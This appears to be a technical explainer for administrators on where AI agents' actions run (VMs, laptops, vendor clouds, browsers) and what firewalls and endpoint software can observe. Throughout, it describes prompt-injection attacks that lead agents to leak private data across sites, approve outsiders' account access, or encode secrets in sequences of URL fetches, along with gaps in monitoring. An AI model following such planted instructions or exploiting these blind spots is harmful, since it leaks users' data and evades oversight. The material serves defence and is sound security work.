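5. The script saves a spreadsheet in the folder, and the file appears on the laptop's disk.

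A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates this virtual machine from the laptop's operating system. If a malicious script took full control of the Linux system, its file and network access would still be restricted by limits enforced from outside the virtual machine. But it could damage the connected folder. To reduce this risk, Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, or allow writing but not deletion.

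Anthropic originally ran the agent loop inside the virtual machine too. If the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the loop onto the laptop and judged the effect on security minimal, because the virtual machine still confines the code. If the machine fails now, Claude can still read files and fetch pages, but shell commands return an error. But file reads and web fetches now depend on permission checks inside the app, which are easier to get wrong than the hypervisor's boundary.

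Local MCP servers also moved out of the virtual machine and onto the laptop itself. Some need to communicate with other programs there, such as databases, and the servers were harder to audit inside the virtual machine. They now run like any other software the user installs. An administrator who reads that Cowork "runs in a virtual machine" could easily miss this exception.

The most detailed current account is Anthropic's *Security and data handling*, a November 2026 page about the version of Claude sold to US government agencies. In that version, the desktop app also calls connectors from the laptop, outside the virtual machine. The administrator's list of permitted destinations applies to the virtual machine's traffic and the app's web fetches, but not to connectors or web search. The check uses domain names, not the IP addresses they resolve to, so it would allow a connection to an internal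 server if a permitted name resolved to that server.

The same desktop app has a Code tab, where commands run directly on the computer under the user's account, not in the virtual machine. On macOS and Linux, the government version runs these commands in an operating-system sandbox when the administrator's network or folder settings restrict access. On Windows, it has no such sandbox, and those settings do not limit what the commands can reach. The same script could therefore have very different access on the same laptop, depending on whether an employee runs it in Cowork or Code.

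Claude can also control desktop applications by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This feature, called computer use, bypasses the virtual machine too. In June 2026, Harmonic Security quoted Anthropic's warning that computer use "has no sandbox between Claude and your applications". An agent allowed to use the accounting program works in the real program, signed in as the employee.

### What endpoint security can see

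When Claude Code runs a command directly on the machine, endpoint security software can detect the new process and which program started it. It can usually detect the same kind of activity from a local MCP server. It can't detect activity inside the virtual machine in a Cowork local session, because the boundary that contains the agent's code also blocks the security software. Anthropic says that from outside, the virtual machine is "an opaque hypervisor process".

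| Action | Where it runs | What endpoint software on the laptop can see |
|---|---|---|
| Shell command in local Claude Code or Codex | On the laptop, sometimes in an operating-system sandbox | The process, the files it opens and its connections |
| File read or web fetch in a Cowork local session | In the Claude desktop app | The app's file activity and connections |
| Local MCP server | On the laptop | The server's process, files and connections |
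| Shell command in a Cowork local session | In the Linux virtual machine | A running virtual machine and changes to files in the connected folder, but not the individual programs |
| Any step on the vendor's servers, including provider-side web search | In the vendor's data centre | Only the laptop's own traffic with the vendor |

Better isolation can therefore make an incident harder to investigate. If a script in the virtual machine searches a connected folder for passwords, the endpoint software cannot detect the script or its command. If Claude Code runs the same script directly on the laptop, the software can detect it and perhaps stop it, but the script can search many more folders.

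Endpoint software also doesn't show why a process ran. If a hidden instruction causes an agent to upload a document through an approved service, the software may record a permitted program opening a permitted file and contacting a permitted site, much as it would if the employee had asked for the upload. An investigator needs the prompt and tool calls to tell the difference.

Cowork can export these events to a company's monitoring system through the OpenTelemetry standard. Anthropic says this lets administrators review activity afterwards, but is not the same as live monitoring. In the government version, Cowork also writes an audit log on the laptop with prompts, responses, tool results and permission decisions. The app doesn't send the log anywhere, so the company has to collect it from the device before the laptop is wiped.

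### Agents inside the user's browser

A browser agent can use websites that have no connector, and it can often start work without asking for a password. Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser, works on the user's open page with the accounts the user has already signed in to. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are browsers with a built-in agent. In all three, the browser's usual protections still restrict the websites' own code, but the agent can read pages and click and type on them as the user.

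The browser sends the agent's requests from the user's network address, with the user's cookies. The agent can open intranet pages that the browser can reach, including pages behind the company's sign-in. It has less access to the disk through the browser than it might have through a local shell command, but many companies keep their most sensitive documents in online accounts that stay open in the browser all day.

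Anthropic also offers a browser inside its desktop app. According to Anthropic, as of November 2026, this browser starts without the user's logins. Users can sign in to individual sites or import cookies from another browser, and cookie import is on by default for most Team and Enterprise organisations. If an administrator later turns import off, cookies already imported stay until they expire or the user clears them. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* explains that the browser runs on the user's computer and stops when the app closes, whereas ChatGPT Work's cloud browser can keep running.

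Both of Claude's browser options ask permission before acting on a new site, block some high-risk sites and check each action. These measures make attacks harder, but they don't restore the separation that browsers have long kept between websites, because the agent can carry information from one site to another.

### How an agent weakens the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy stops a script on one website from reading data on another. An origin is a page's protocol, hostname and port, such as "https", "bank.example" and 443. If a user has a bank account open in one tab and a forum in another, a script on the forum page cannot read the bank page. The policy restricts only scripts, so the user can still copy a balance from the bank page and paste it into the forum.

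A browser agent can copy data from one site to another without the user deciding to. For example, it might read a bank page for one task and keep the text in its interaction history. If it then visits a forum, it might follow a hidden instruction there and type the account details into a comment. The browser's same-origin policy doesn't stop this transfer because the forum's script never reads the bank page.

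Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often this happens. They built imitations of private pages, such as banking, email and insurance pages, and paired them with imitations of public pages, such as GitHub issues, Reddit posts and Google Forms. An agent first completed an ordinary task on the private page, then visited a public page containing a malicious instruction. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the private data the attacker wanted.

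The researchers tested five browser agents. In BrowserOS, an open-source browser running the model GPT-5.4, handwritten attacks succeeded in 3% of runs when they tried to move data from a personnel page to Reddit, but in every run for most types of transfer into Google Forms. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. The researchers had to operate Atlas by hand, so they tested each of the fifty pairs of page types only three times, which is too few to conclude much about any one pair.

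These rates come from pages that the researchers designed for the attack, and ordinary browsing is much safer. When the agent visited the two pages in turn without a malicious instruction, the researchers saw no violations. They did see violations in one setting without an attacker, where a public page contained a private page in a frame. When the user asked BrowserOS to summarise everything and put the summary in a text box, it copied the private data in every run.

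The proposed fix, SOPGuard, labels each piece of data with its origin. When the agent summarises or calculates something, the model identifies which earlier data it used, and the new text inherits those labels. Before the agent types text into a page from a different origin, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user. In BrowserOS, it reduced the measured violation rate to zero and increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79%, with no significant loss in task performance.

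Using SOPGuard was more reliable than trying to recognise malicious pages. One detector, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of malicious pages but flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the type of site. SOPGuard, however, depends on the model to trace where its text came from and on the user to read the warning. If people approve its prompts as readily as they approved Claude Code's, it will let through some of the transfers it detects.

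A single web page can also contain material from many companies, such as adverts, payment forms and chat boxes. When an outside company's script writes directly into a page, the browser treats the result as the site's own. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, tested this standard method on copies of 1,270 real pages and found that it attributed 58.7% of outside elements to the wrong party. An agent that reads the page as plain text or a screenshot has even less information about where each element came from.

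Iqbal's system, INTACT, records who created or changed each element. It then shows the model one element at a time, and the model can act only on the element it is reading. If an advert contains the words "click the other company's offer", the model does not see those words when it decides what to do with the other offer. INTACT asks the user before it acts on an outside company's element.

In tests on 1,091 pages, 12.8% of attacks got past INTACT's planner, and each of these led at most to a request for the user's consent. With a conventional planner that read the whole page, 73.1% succeeded. Iqbal had told the model to behave as if an attacker had already persuaded it, so the comparison shows how much the separation helps when the model's judgement has failed. The 73.1% figure does not measure how often commercial browsers fail. INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks, and it cannot compare two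 prices on a page because its planner never receives both together. It handles only one page at a time, so it would not replace SOPGuard's checks between sites.

An attacker can also exploit the user's open sessions without moving text between sites. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked an agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A note on the page said that an access review was blocking the work and told the reader to choose the default option. The agent followed a link and approved an outside program's request for access to the account. In a second test, a similar note made the agent register an outside web address to receive the account's billing events.

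The attack succeeded in all 73 runs without a defence, with agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. When harmless text replaced the note, the agents made no such request in any of 92 runs. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 access-approval attacks still succeeded. Hossen used a test server that required no password or second confirmation for approval. A real service that required either might stop the agent.

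Hossen then moved the check to the service that receives the request. Before the agent started, the service received a list of exactly what the user's task permitted. Although the agents were as easy to mislead as before, the service rejected the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs. It also allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. For this to work outside the laboratory, online services would have to accept such a list from the user's agent.

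Until they do, a company has reason to limit which accounts a browser agent can use. An approval like the one in Hossen's test can give an outsider lasting access. The outsider can then use its own servers to collect data after the employee has closed the laptop, and the company's endpoint software will have recorded only a browser visiting a genuine website.

### Local execution still sends data to the vendor

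An agent "runs locally" when its actions take place on the user's device. Like Codex in the earlier README example, the other local agents normally use a model in a data centre and send it whatever they need to read. The data Claude Code sends includes the user's prompts and the model's earlier replies. When the software company Speedscale captured Claude Code's traffic to Anthropic, it also found directory listings and file contents.

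Keeping a file on the laptop doesn't keep its contents there if a local agent reads it. An employee might connect a folder of contracts to a local agent because company policy forbids uploading them to a website. When the agent opens a contract, it sends the text to the agent's vendor, which is probably the kind of disclosure the policy was meant to prevent.

Where an agent runs does not determine how long the vendor keeps the data. In 2026, Anthropic normally kept Claude Code data from business customers for 30 days, and offered Enterprise customers the option not to have it stored. It kept data from consumers for up to five years if they allowed Anthropic to use it to improve its models. OpenAI warns that it may store messages and task context in the cloud even when Work runs locally.

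The government version of Claude keeps conversation histories only on the device. It still sends model requests to a secure government cloud, but the service doesn't retain their contents. Other organisations can have Cowork use a model through a different provider, such as Amazon or Google Cloud. According to Harmonic Security, as of June 2026, no conversation data reached Anthropic when Cowork used either of those two. The data still left the laptop and went to the chosen provider's data centre.

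Local sessions can also leave an extra copy of a file's contents on the device. Claude Code stores its transcripts in plain text for 30 days by default so that users can resume their work. A transcript may still contain passages from a confidential file after the user deletes it. Full-disk encryption protects the transcripts if someone steals a laptop that is switched off, but any program running under the user's account can probably read them.

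The surest way to keep a particular file from the vendor is to stop the agent from reading it. OpenAI says Codex administrators can block the agent from reading chosen files, such as those that hold passwords, and still let it edit the rest of the project. In Claude Code, a sandbox rule that blocks reading a file applies only to shell commands, so the user also needs a permission rule for Claude's file-reading tool. Without that rule, the agent can open the file with the tool and send its contents to the model.

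## Answers from a cached or indexed copy

An agent can answer a question about a web page from a copy that the model provider made earlier. This is called cached retrieval, and it works the same way for local and cloud sessions because the copies are on the provider's servers.

### How cached retrieval works

The provider runs a crawler, a program that follows links across the public web and saves the pages it finds. The provider then indexes the saved pages so that a search can find the relevant ones quickly. Each website's log records the crawler's visit but nothing that connects the visit to a user.

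Days or months later, an employee asks an agent about one of those pages. The model writes a search query, and the provider's search tool looks it up in the index and returns text from the stored copies. The website receives no request, so its owner can't tell that anyone has read the page. The provider still receives the query, along with the rest of the conversation.

A live search may send the query to an outside search company, and if the agent then opens a result, that website also receives a request. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* lists reducing the disclosure of queries to outside search companies as one purpose of searching stored pages.

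### Codex's search modes

According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex's web search is on by default for local tasks and returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. The user can change the `web_search` setting to get live results instead or to turn the tool off.

Version 0.142.0, released on June 22, 2026, added a fourth mode called "indexed", according to Daniel Vaughan's *Indexed Web Search*. Vaughan's guide is unofficial, but it cites OpenAI's changelog and the code change that introduced the mode. OpenAI's configuration guide listed only the other three modes shortly before that release, so the details of indexed mode are worth checking against the current documentation.

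| Mode | Source of search results | Live pages the search tool can open | When Codex uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | None | None | When a user or administrator selects it |
| Cached | OpenAI's index | None | By default |
| Indexed | Live search | Only those whose addresses OpenAI's servers approve | When a user selects it |
| Live | Live search | Any public page | When a user selects it, and by default with full access |

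The default search mode changes from cached to live when a user starts Codex with `--yolo` or any other setting that gives its commands full access to the computer. The agent may then read a page that an attacker edited a minute ago, while its commands can open the user's files and connect to any server. Someone who needs full access can avoid this combination by explicitly setting the search mode to cached.

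A project's configuration file can also change the search mode. Once a programmer marks the project as trusted, that file overrides the programmer's own. If the programmer has chosen cached search but a trusted project they downloaded selects live search, Codex will use live search in that project.

Administrators can prevent both changes. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes a policy setting, `allowed_web_search_modes`, that lists the modes users may choose. If the list contains only "cached", Codex won't search live even in a full-access session. An empty list turns web search off. Vaughan's example policy file instead uses `web_search`, the name of the user's own setting, so an administrator who copies it should check whether it restricts anything.

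The policy also has to reach the computer. Codex can download it from OpenAI when an employee signs in, but OpenAI says that if the download fails and the computer has no valid saved copy, Codex continues without the policy. An administrator can avoid relying on the download by installing the policy through device management or as a system file.

Codex's search mode applies only to its search tool. If the user has turned on network access for commands, a command can download the live page. The search mode also doesn't cover Codex's browser features, which administrators can disable through separate settings.

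Unlike Codex, two of OpenAI's APIs for building agents search the live web by default. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide to its Responses API, gave live access as the default and described a setting, `external_web_access`, that can restrict the tool to stored results. An older version of the tool, `web_search_preview`, ignores that setting and always searches live. OpenAI's *Web search* page for the Agents API also gives live access as the default once a programmer has added the tool. A team that tries out an agent in Codex and then rebuilds it through either API will therefore move from stored pages to live ones unless it changes the setting.

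### How much private data an address can carry

Suppose a hidden instruction causes an agent to send a secret to an attacker who can read a website's log. The amount the agent can send depends on which addresses it can request. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits of information, so a choice between two carries one bit.

If the agent can compose any address on the attacker's site, it can write the secret into the address. Each character from a 64-symbol alphabet carries 6 bits, so 100 characters carry 600 bits, or 75 bytes, which is enough for a person's name, street address and telephone number.

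If the agent can open only 1,024 addresses, all chosen before it saw the secret, none of them contains private data. But the agent's choice of which one to open can still convey 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Three fetches are enough to send a nine-digit number, which has a billion possible values, since there are about 1.07 billion ways to choose three addresses in order. Radware's ZombieAgent attack encoded data in the choice and order of addresses in this way.

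If the agent can read only cached copies, the website receives no requests and therefore no bits, however many pages the agent reads.

A limit on addresses protects long secrets much better than short ones. With 1,024 addresses to choose from, leaking a 30,000-character contract stored at one byte per character would take 24,000 fetches, while leaking a six-digit security code would take two. One fetch could leak the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company plans to buy a competitor.

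The three-fetch calculation assumes the attacker can see requests for all 1,024 addresses, tell which requests belong to the same session, and know their order. It also assumes the agent follows the code without mistakes. Without the order, three addresses give only about 179 million combinations, so the agent needs a fourth fetch. The attacker can also see when each request arrives, which could add some information.

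The zero figure for a cached read assumes the provider doesn't fetch a page live when its store has no copy. It also excludes the query the provider receives, which may contain private data, and any requests other tools make in the same session. In Codex's indexed mode, the query runs live, so an outside search company might also receive it.

### Checking live links against a public index

OpenAI also uses an index to decide which live pages ChatGPT can open automatically. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) explains the method. A crawler records addresses it finds on the public web and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address on its own, it checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address.

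If the crawler found the address independently, ChatGPT opens it, because the address is unlikely to contain this user's private data. Otherwise, ChatGPT either looks for another website or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. Opening the page is still a live fetch, so the website receives a request.

OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted websites, though a list would be simpler. Many reputable sites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address, so an attacker could route a request through a trusted site to an untrusted one. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings that people tend to click through.

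OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* calls this protection Safe Url. Safe Url also applies to page visits in the Atlas browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, the feature that Radware exploited in ShadowLeak.

The check blocks an address that the agent has just composed to contain a secret, so it largely removes the 600-bit case. It doesn't remove the 10-bit case, because an attacker can publish many pages and wait for the crawler to record them. According to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical paper that an agent can still leak data by choosing among recorded addresses.

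Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This would disrupt a code that uses one address per character, since most words and numbers repeat a character. It would make little difference with a large set of addresses, because three different addresses from the set of 1,024 could still convey the nine-digit number.

Data-loss prevention software would have trouble detecting this kind of leak even if it could inspect every request, because each request contains only an ordinary public address. The software would have to recognise a suspicious sequence of visits.

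Codex's indexed mode appears to use a similar check. Vaughan reports that Codex labels each request `index_gated_web_access` and that OpenAI's servers then decide which pages it can open. Users can't add their own addresses to the approved set. Vaughan rates the risk of prompt injection in this mode as low, reasoning that it keeps the agent away from pages an attacker controls. Whether it does depends on how OpenAI approves addresses. If OpenAI approves any page a crawler has recorded, an attacker's page can qualify too. Vaughan also notes that the short extracts in live search results can contain malicious instructions.

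### Offline web search in ChatGPT

With offline web search, ChatGPT searches pages stored by OpenAI instead of the live web. As of late 2026, OpenAI offers it to some organisations, including certain business, education, healthcare and government customers. Some regulated workspaces have it by default. In others, OpenAI turns it on for the whole workspace, or an administrator assigns people to a role that uses Lockdown Mode.

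ChatGPT can read a page an employee links to only if OpenAI has a copy. When there is no copy, the employee can paste the text, upload the document or, if the organisation allows it, use live search. ChatGPT may not label offline search, so a failed link or an old result may be the only sign that search is offline.

Offline search doesn't turn off connectors, which administrators control separately. An agent that can search only stored web pages could therefore still read the company's current email through a connector. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* says that a workspace's search controls apply to custom versions of ChatGPT made within the workspace, but not to those made by third parties.

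### What Lockdown Mode disables

Lockdown Mode combines cached browsing with limits on ChatGPT's other outside connections. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February. The June release that Willison discussed extended it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. OpenAI designed it for people at high risk of attack, such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users.

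As of December 2026, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the following restrictions:

- ChatGPT can browse only cached web content.
- It can't retrieve images from the web, and may not display images in ordinary responses.
- Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable.
- Users can't give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace.
- ChatGPT can't download files for data analysis, but it can analyse files that the user uploads.

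Several of these restrictions block routes that researchers have used in attacks, such as image requests in EchoLeak and Deep Research in ShadowLeak. Neither route should be available in Lockdown Mode, even if the model tries to follow a hidden instruction.

Connected apps are harder to restrict because people often need them for work. On personal and self-managed business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app action that changes data, where these conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, the administrator decides which apps and actions to allow, and Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every app.

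A single permitted app can undo much of the protection. If ChatGPT can post comments on a public page, as in Willison's GitHub example, the limits on web browsing don't stop it from putting confidential text in a comment. OpenAI therefore advises administrators to avoid actions that change data unless they can confirm that an attacker can't see the result. Actions that only read data are less likely to send it out, but they can supply the private data that another action leaks.

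Lockdown Mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it doesn't restrict Codex's network access. Users with personal accounts can also turn it off for a single chat. ZombieAgent planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory. If a malicious file did the same during a protected chat, those instructions might take effect in a later chat where the user had turned Lockdown Mode off.

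OpenAI warns that data could still escape through apps, unexpected combinations of features or new attack techniques. Hidden instructions can also make the answers wrong.

### Old, missing and malicious copies

A stored copy may be out of date. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh a particular page within any set time, and its search results may not include the date of the copy, so the user may not be able to find out how old it is. Suppose ChatGPT takes a price from a copy made last month and cites the supplier's page. An employee who clicks the citation will see today's page, perhaps with a different price, and may conclude that ChatGPT invented the old one.

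An outdated copy can also create a security problem. If a software project announces a serious flaw, a coding agent that relies on cached search may find a page saved before the announcement and recommend the vulnerable version. A programmer could use live search for that question or check the announcement directly.

For some work, a cached copy's missing date is a bigger problem than its age. A compliance officer may have to prove what was on a regulator's page on a particular date, and a cached result without a date can't prove that. OpenAI recommends using an official document, an archived record or an uploaded file instead.

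Other pages never enter the store. A site may use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages, or it may block automated visitors. Crawlers also tend to miss new or rarely visited pages, pages behind a login, and pages that build their content with scripts. Offline search is therefore likely to work well for an established reference page but badly for a dashboard or a small supplier's new price list.

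Stored pages can contain malicious instructions too. OpenAI says that cached search reduces exposure to malicious content on live pages, but tells Codex users to treat the results as untrusted. Vaughan describes cached pages as "sanitised", which OpenAI does not promise.

Cached search slows attackers down. On a live website, an attacker can change the page between visits, show different text to different visitors, and check the server log to see whether an agent has followed an instruction. With a stored copy, the attacker has to wait for the crawler to return before a new version takes effect, and the server log doesn't record who reads the copy. This makes it harder to refine an attack over many attempts, a method that raised the success rate in Anthropic's tests. An attacker with access to the same search tool can still practise on their own account.

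A copy can also remain available after access to the original is restricted. Suppose a company makes a private code repository public by mistake and makes it private again an hour later. If a crawler copied the code during that hour, an AI service may still be able to quote it. Making the repository private doesn't remove the copy, so the company should replace any passwords or access keys in the code and ask the index's operator to delete the copy.

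### Copies of company documents

Some AI products also index a company's own files, so an agent can search the index without contacting the file store for each question. OpenAI notes that indexing can reduce ChatGPT's outbound requests, but that an index chosen by an administrator can still expose sensitive information.

A company index must track who may read each document. It can copy the list of permitted readers along with the text, which makes searches fast, but a permission change in the file store has no effect on searches until the index next synchronises. Alternatively, it can check the file store during each search to see whether the user may open each document. This keeps permissions current but makes searches slower and requires a live connection.

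Suppose an index copies files and their permissions every night at midnight. On Monday, the personnel department saves a plan for job cuts in a folder that all managers can open, and the index copies it that night. On Tuesday morning, someone notices the mistake and limits the folder to three people. The file store now blocks everyone else, but until midnight the other managers could still get a summary of the plan from the agent. If the department had deleted the plan instead, the same delay could have kept it available.

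OpenAI says that an app's access in ChatGPT doesn't override permissions in the connected system, but the help page for Lockdown Mode doesn't say how soon a change to those permissions reaches an index. Before turning on an indexed source, an administrator should ask the vendor how long the index takes to process a permission change and how long a deletion takes, since the two may differ.

The administrator can also measure the delay by putting an unusual phrase in a harmless test document, waiting until a test account can find it through the agent, and then removing that account's access in the file store. The delay is the time from then until the agent stops finding the phrase. The administrator should repeat the test with a deleted document. Each question should be asked in a new conversation so that the agent can't repeat an earlier answer.

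Indexing also affects which records an investigator can use. When the indexing service copies a folder, the file store's log normally shows the service reading every file. When an employee later asks the agent about one of those files, the answer comes from the index, so the file store may record nothing. To find out who saw a plan for job cuts, for example, the company would need the AI vendor's records of searches and answers.

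Updating the index doesn't remove text from earlier answers. If the agent summarised the plan for a manager on Tuesday afternoon, the summary stays in that manager's conversation after the document is gone from the index. The company has to find and delete the conversation separately.

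## Tasks that use both the vendor's servers and the user's device

During a single task, an agent might read a file on the user's laptop, run code in the vendor's data centre and query a database in the company's network. The company's controls apply to only some of these steps, so an administrator has to work out where each step runs.

### A cloud session that opens a file on the laptop

Suppose an employee in the office asks Cowork to update a budget spreadsheet on their laptop. The spending records are in an online accounting service, and the exchange rates are on a bank's website. The employee starts the task in the Claude desktop app, but it runs as a cloud session, which is the default.

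To get the spreadsheet, the agent loop on Anthropic's servers sends a request to the desktop app. According to Anthropic, its service relays messages between the session and the laptop. The app can open only folders that the employee has connected, and each request must pass a check of the employee's permissions before it runs.

The app sends back a copy of that one file and leaves the rest of the folder on the laptop, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. From then on, Anthropic's servers process the contents. If Claude writes a script to add up the columns, the script works on the copy in the cloud sandbox. Claude can then save the new budget to the connected folder through the app.

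Anthropic's architecture overview doesn't describe how this exchange looks to a perimeter firewall, so the following is inferred from the route. A laptop behind an office firewall normally can't accept connections from the internet, so the app probably opens the connection itself. The firewall could then measure the timing and volume of the encrypted traffic between the laptop and Anthropic. Sending the budget to a cloud session would look much like attaching it to a chat. A proxy that decrypts the traffic might show which file left the laptop, if the app accepts the company's certificate.

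| Step | Where the action runs | What the office firewall can see |
|---|---|---|
| Read the spreadsheet | Desktop app on the laptop | Encrypted traffic with Anthropic |
| Add up the columns | Cloud sandbox | No traffic for this step |
| Get the spending records through a connector | Anthropic's servers | No traffic for this step |
| Look up exchange rates in the desktop app's browser | The laptop | A connection to the bank's website |
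| Save the new spreadsheet | Desktop app on the laptop | Encrypted traffic with Anthropic |

If the employee closes the desktop app, the session keeps running but loses access to the local files and browser. Code in the sandbox and remote connectors continue to work, and Claude can presumably still use the copy it has already fetched. Shutting the laptop therefore does not stop the task. A budget update scheduled for six in the morning would also run while the laptop is off, but it could not use any spreadsheet stored only on the laptop.

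As of late 2026, a cloud session can use connected folders only if the employee started it in the desktop app or scheduled it. The employee can steer that session from a phone, but a session started on the phone can't open the folders, even if the desktop app is running at the office.

Anthropic tells individual subscribers that deleting a session also deletes the copies Claude fetched for it, under its usual retention practices. Deleting only the original spreadsheet from the laptop would presumably leave the copy in the session.

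### Where connector calls start

When Claude uses a connector that is a remote MCP server, the call comes from Anthropic's cloud rather than the user's own network, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*. This applies to Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps and to Cowork. The server must accept connections from the public internet on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. If a company's wiki has an MCP server that is available only through the VPN, an employee's browser can reach it, but a connector in Claude on the same laptop can't.

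A local MCP server sends requests through the device's network connection, so it can use the VPN and is subject to the company's proxy and endpoint software.

Anthropic's help pages conflict on whether a cloud session can use these local servers. The page about Cowork on different devices lists local connectors among the features that work through an open desktop app, even in a cloud session. The page about custom connectors says that cloud sessions can't use them. An administrator can prevent their use on managed laptops by turning off local MCP servers. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions can then use only the desktop app's file tools, which can access only the connected folders.

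Anthropic stores the credentials for a remote connector in encrypted form and uses them to make the calls. The employee normally signs in on the service's own page through OAuth, a standard that gives an application a revocable token instead of the user's password. Some connectors use a fixed API key instead, and on Team and Enterprise plans all users of such a connector share the key. A local MCP server typically keeps its credentials on the device, often in a configuration file.

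With a shared key, the accounting service's log could show that someone at the company had opened the payroll, but not who. According to Anthropic, its outgoing calls in spring 2026 came from a single range of 2,048 addresses, whichever employee had made the request. Anthropic also doesn't forward users' IP addresses or IDs to MCP servers. If each employee signs in individually through OAuth, the service can record who opened the payroll.

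Some products, such as Claude Code, connect to remote servers directly from the user's computer and handle their own sign-in there. A service that accepts connections only from Anthropic's addresses will therefore reject Claude Code, but Claude Code may be able to reach an internal server that Cowork can't. *Secure MCP Tunnel* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the same difference among OpenAI's products. As of May 2026, Codex CLI could use an internal MCP server from a computer on the same network, but Codex Cloud and ChatGPT could not reach it directly.

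Some organisations get the model for Claude's desktop app through another company's service. Anthropic says that in those deployments, as in the government version, the app connects from the device to the MCP servers that an administrator has set up. The app can therefore reach a connector by two routes, depending on how the organisation bought it.

Removing a connector deletes its tokens from Anthropic's systems, but the service that issued them may keep accepting them until they expire. This matters mainly if someone could have copied a token before the connector was removed. In that case, the company should also revoke access at the service.

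### Web search inside a local session

When an employee uses a local Cowork session to check whether a supplier is being sued, the search runs on the provider's servers, so the laptop sends no request to a search engine. According to Anthropic, the search traffic takes the same route as the model traffic and needs no extra firewall rule.

If the agent then opens a search result, the laptop requests the page, so the domain name of the court or newspaper passes through the company's DNS filter. The company's network records therefore show the site but not the search that led to it. If the agent answers from the search results alone, the records show only a connection to the model provider.

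An organisation that uses Claude Desktop with another company's model service can move the search onto the device. The app then contacts a search company directly, and the firewall has to allow that company's address. The organisation can instead point the app at a search index inside its own network, so outside search companies don't see the query, though the model provider still does.

Moving the search to employees' laptops also puts the search key on them. If every laptop uses the same key, an employee can extract it. Anthropic says that person could only run up the bill, since the key gives no access to data.

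Administrators of these deployments can also reroute page fetches to the company's own MCP server. Users still see a tool called Web Fetch, but the server makes the request, so the tool's name isn't enough to tell which machine opened a page. The server might run in another building and reach private addresses that the laptop can't.

### Controlling a desktop task from a phone

An employee on a train can use a phone to give work to an agent on an office computer. According to OpenAI's *Remote connections*, as of May 2026, the phone sends prompts, approvals and follow-up messages to Codex on the connected computer. Codex runs commands on that computer and uses its files, credentials, MCP servers and signed-in websites. OpenAI relays the messages, so the computer doesn't have to accept connections from the public internet.

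A programmer may also have connected Codex on the office computer to a development server through SSH, a standard way to control another computer over a network. In that case, the phone still connects to the office computer, but the commands run on the development server and use its files.

Remote control from a phone at first required a Mac, but OpenAI's *Working on your phone* covers both Macs and PCs. A remote-controlled task stops if the computer goes to sleep or loses its network connection, or if the app closes. OpenAI also notes that controlling a desktop Codex task from a phone doesn't add it to the user's web or mobile chat history, so someone who reviews only that history would miss it. *Working on your phone* also describes ChatGPT Work tasks that start on the phone. These look similar to the user but run in the cloud, so they can't directly open files on the office computer, and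 they continue when it is off.

Anthropic's *Claude Code on mobile* lists three ways to direct Claude Code from a phone. The first is an ordinary cloud session. The second, Remote Control, connects the phone to a Claude Code session on the user's computer. With the third, Dispatch, the user messages a task to the desktop app, which determines how to run it. Dispatch sends programming tasks to Claude Code and office work to Cowork, according to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*. As of late 2026, Dispatch is closed to new users.

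In a Remote Control session, commands and file access stay on the computer. Anthropic says it stores the session's transcript on its servers while the phone is connected, to keep the devices in sync. If the user attaches a photo on the phone, Claude Code downloads it to the computer.

With remote control, a personal phone on a mobile network can start commands on a managed computer inside the office. The office firewall probably handles only the traffic between that computer and the vendor. Endpoint software can detect the commands but may have no record that the instruction came from a phone. The safeguards are mostly in the vendor's account system. OpenAI requires the phone and computer to use the same account and workspace, and Anthropic doesn't let a phone user select the mode that bypasses permission prompts. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* says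 the feature is off on Team and Enterprise plans until an administrator enables it.

### Running the tools in the customer's network

A company can also leave the agent loop with the vendor and run the agent's tools on machines it controls. Anthropic offers this in Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers who build their own agents. Suppose a bank wants an agent to investigate a fault in its payment software. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how the work would proceed:

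1. The bank's developer creates a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
2. A worker, which is a program in the bank's network, contacts Anthropic and claims the session.
3. The model asks for a command that searches the payment code.
4. The worker runs the command inside the bank's network and sends the output to Anthropic.
5. The agent loop at Anthropic gives the output to the model, which chooses the next action.

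The worker needs only outbound encrypted web access. The bank's firewall, logs and endpoint software can apply to the search command, which they couldn't if it ran in Anthropic's cloud sandbox. If no worker is running, the session waits in the queue.

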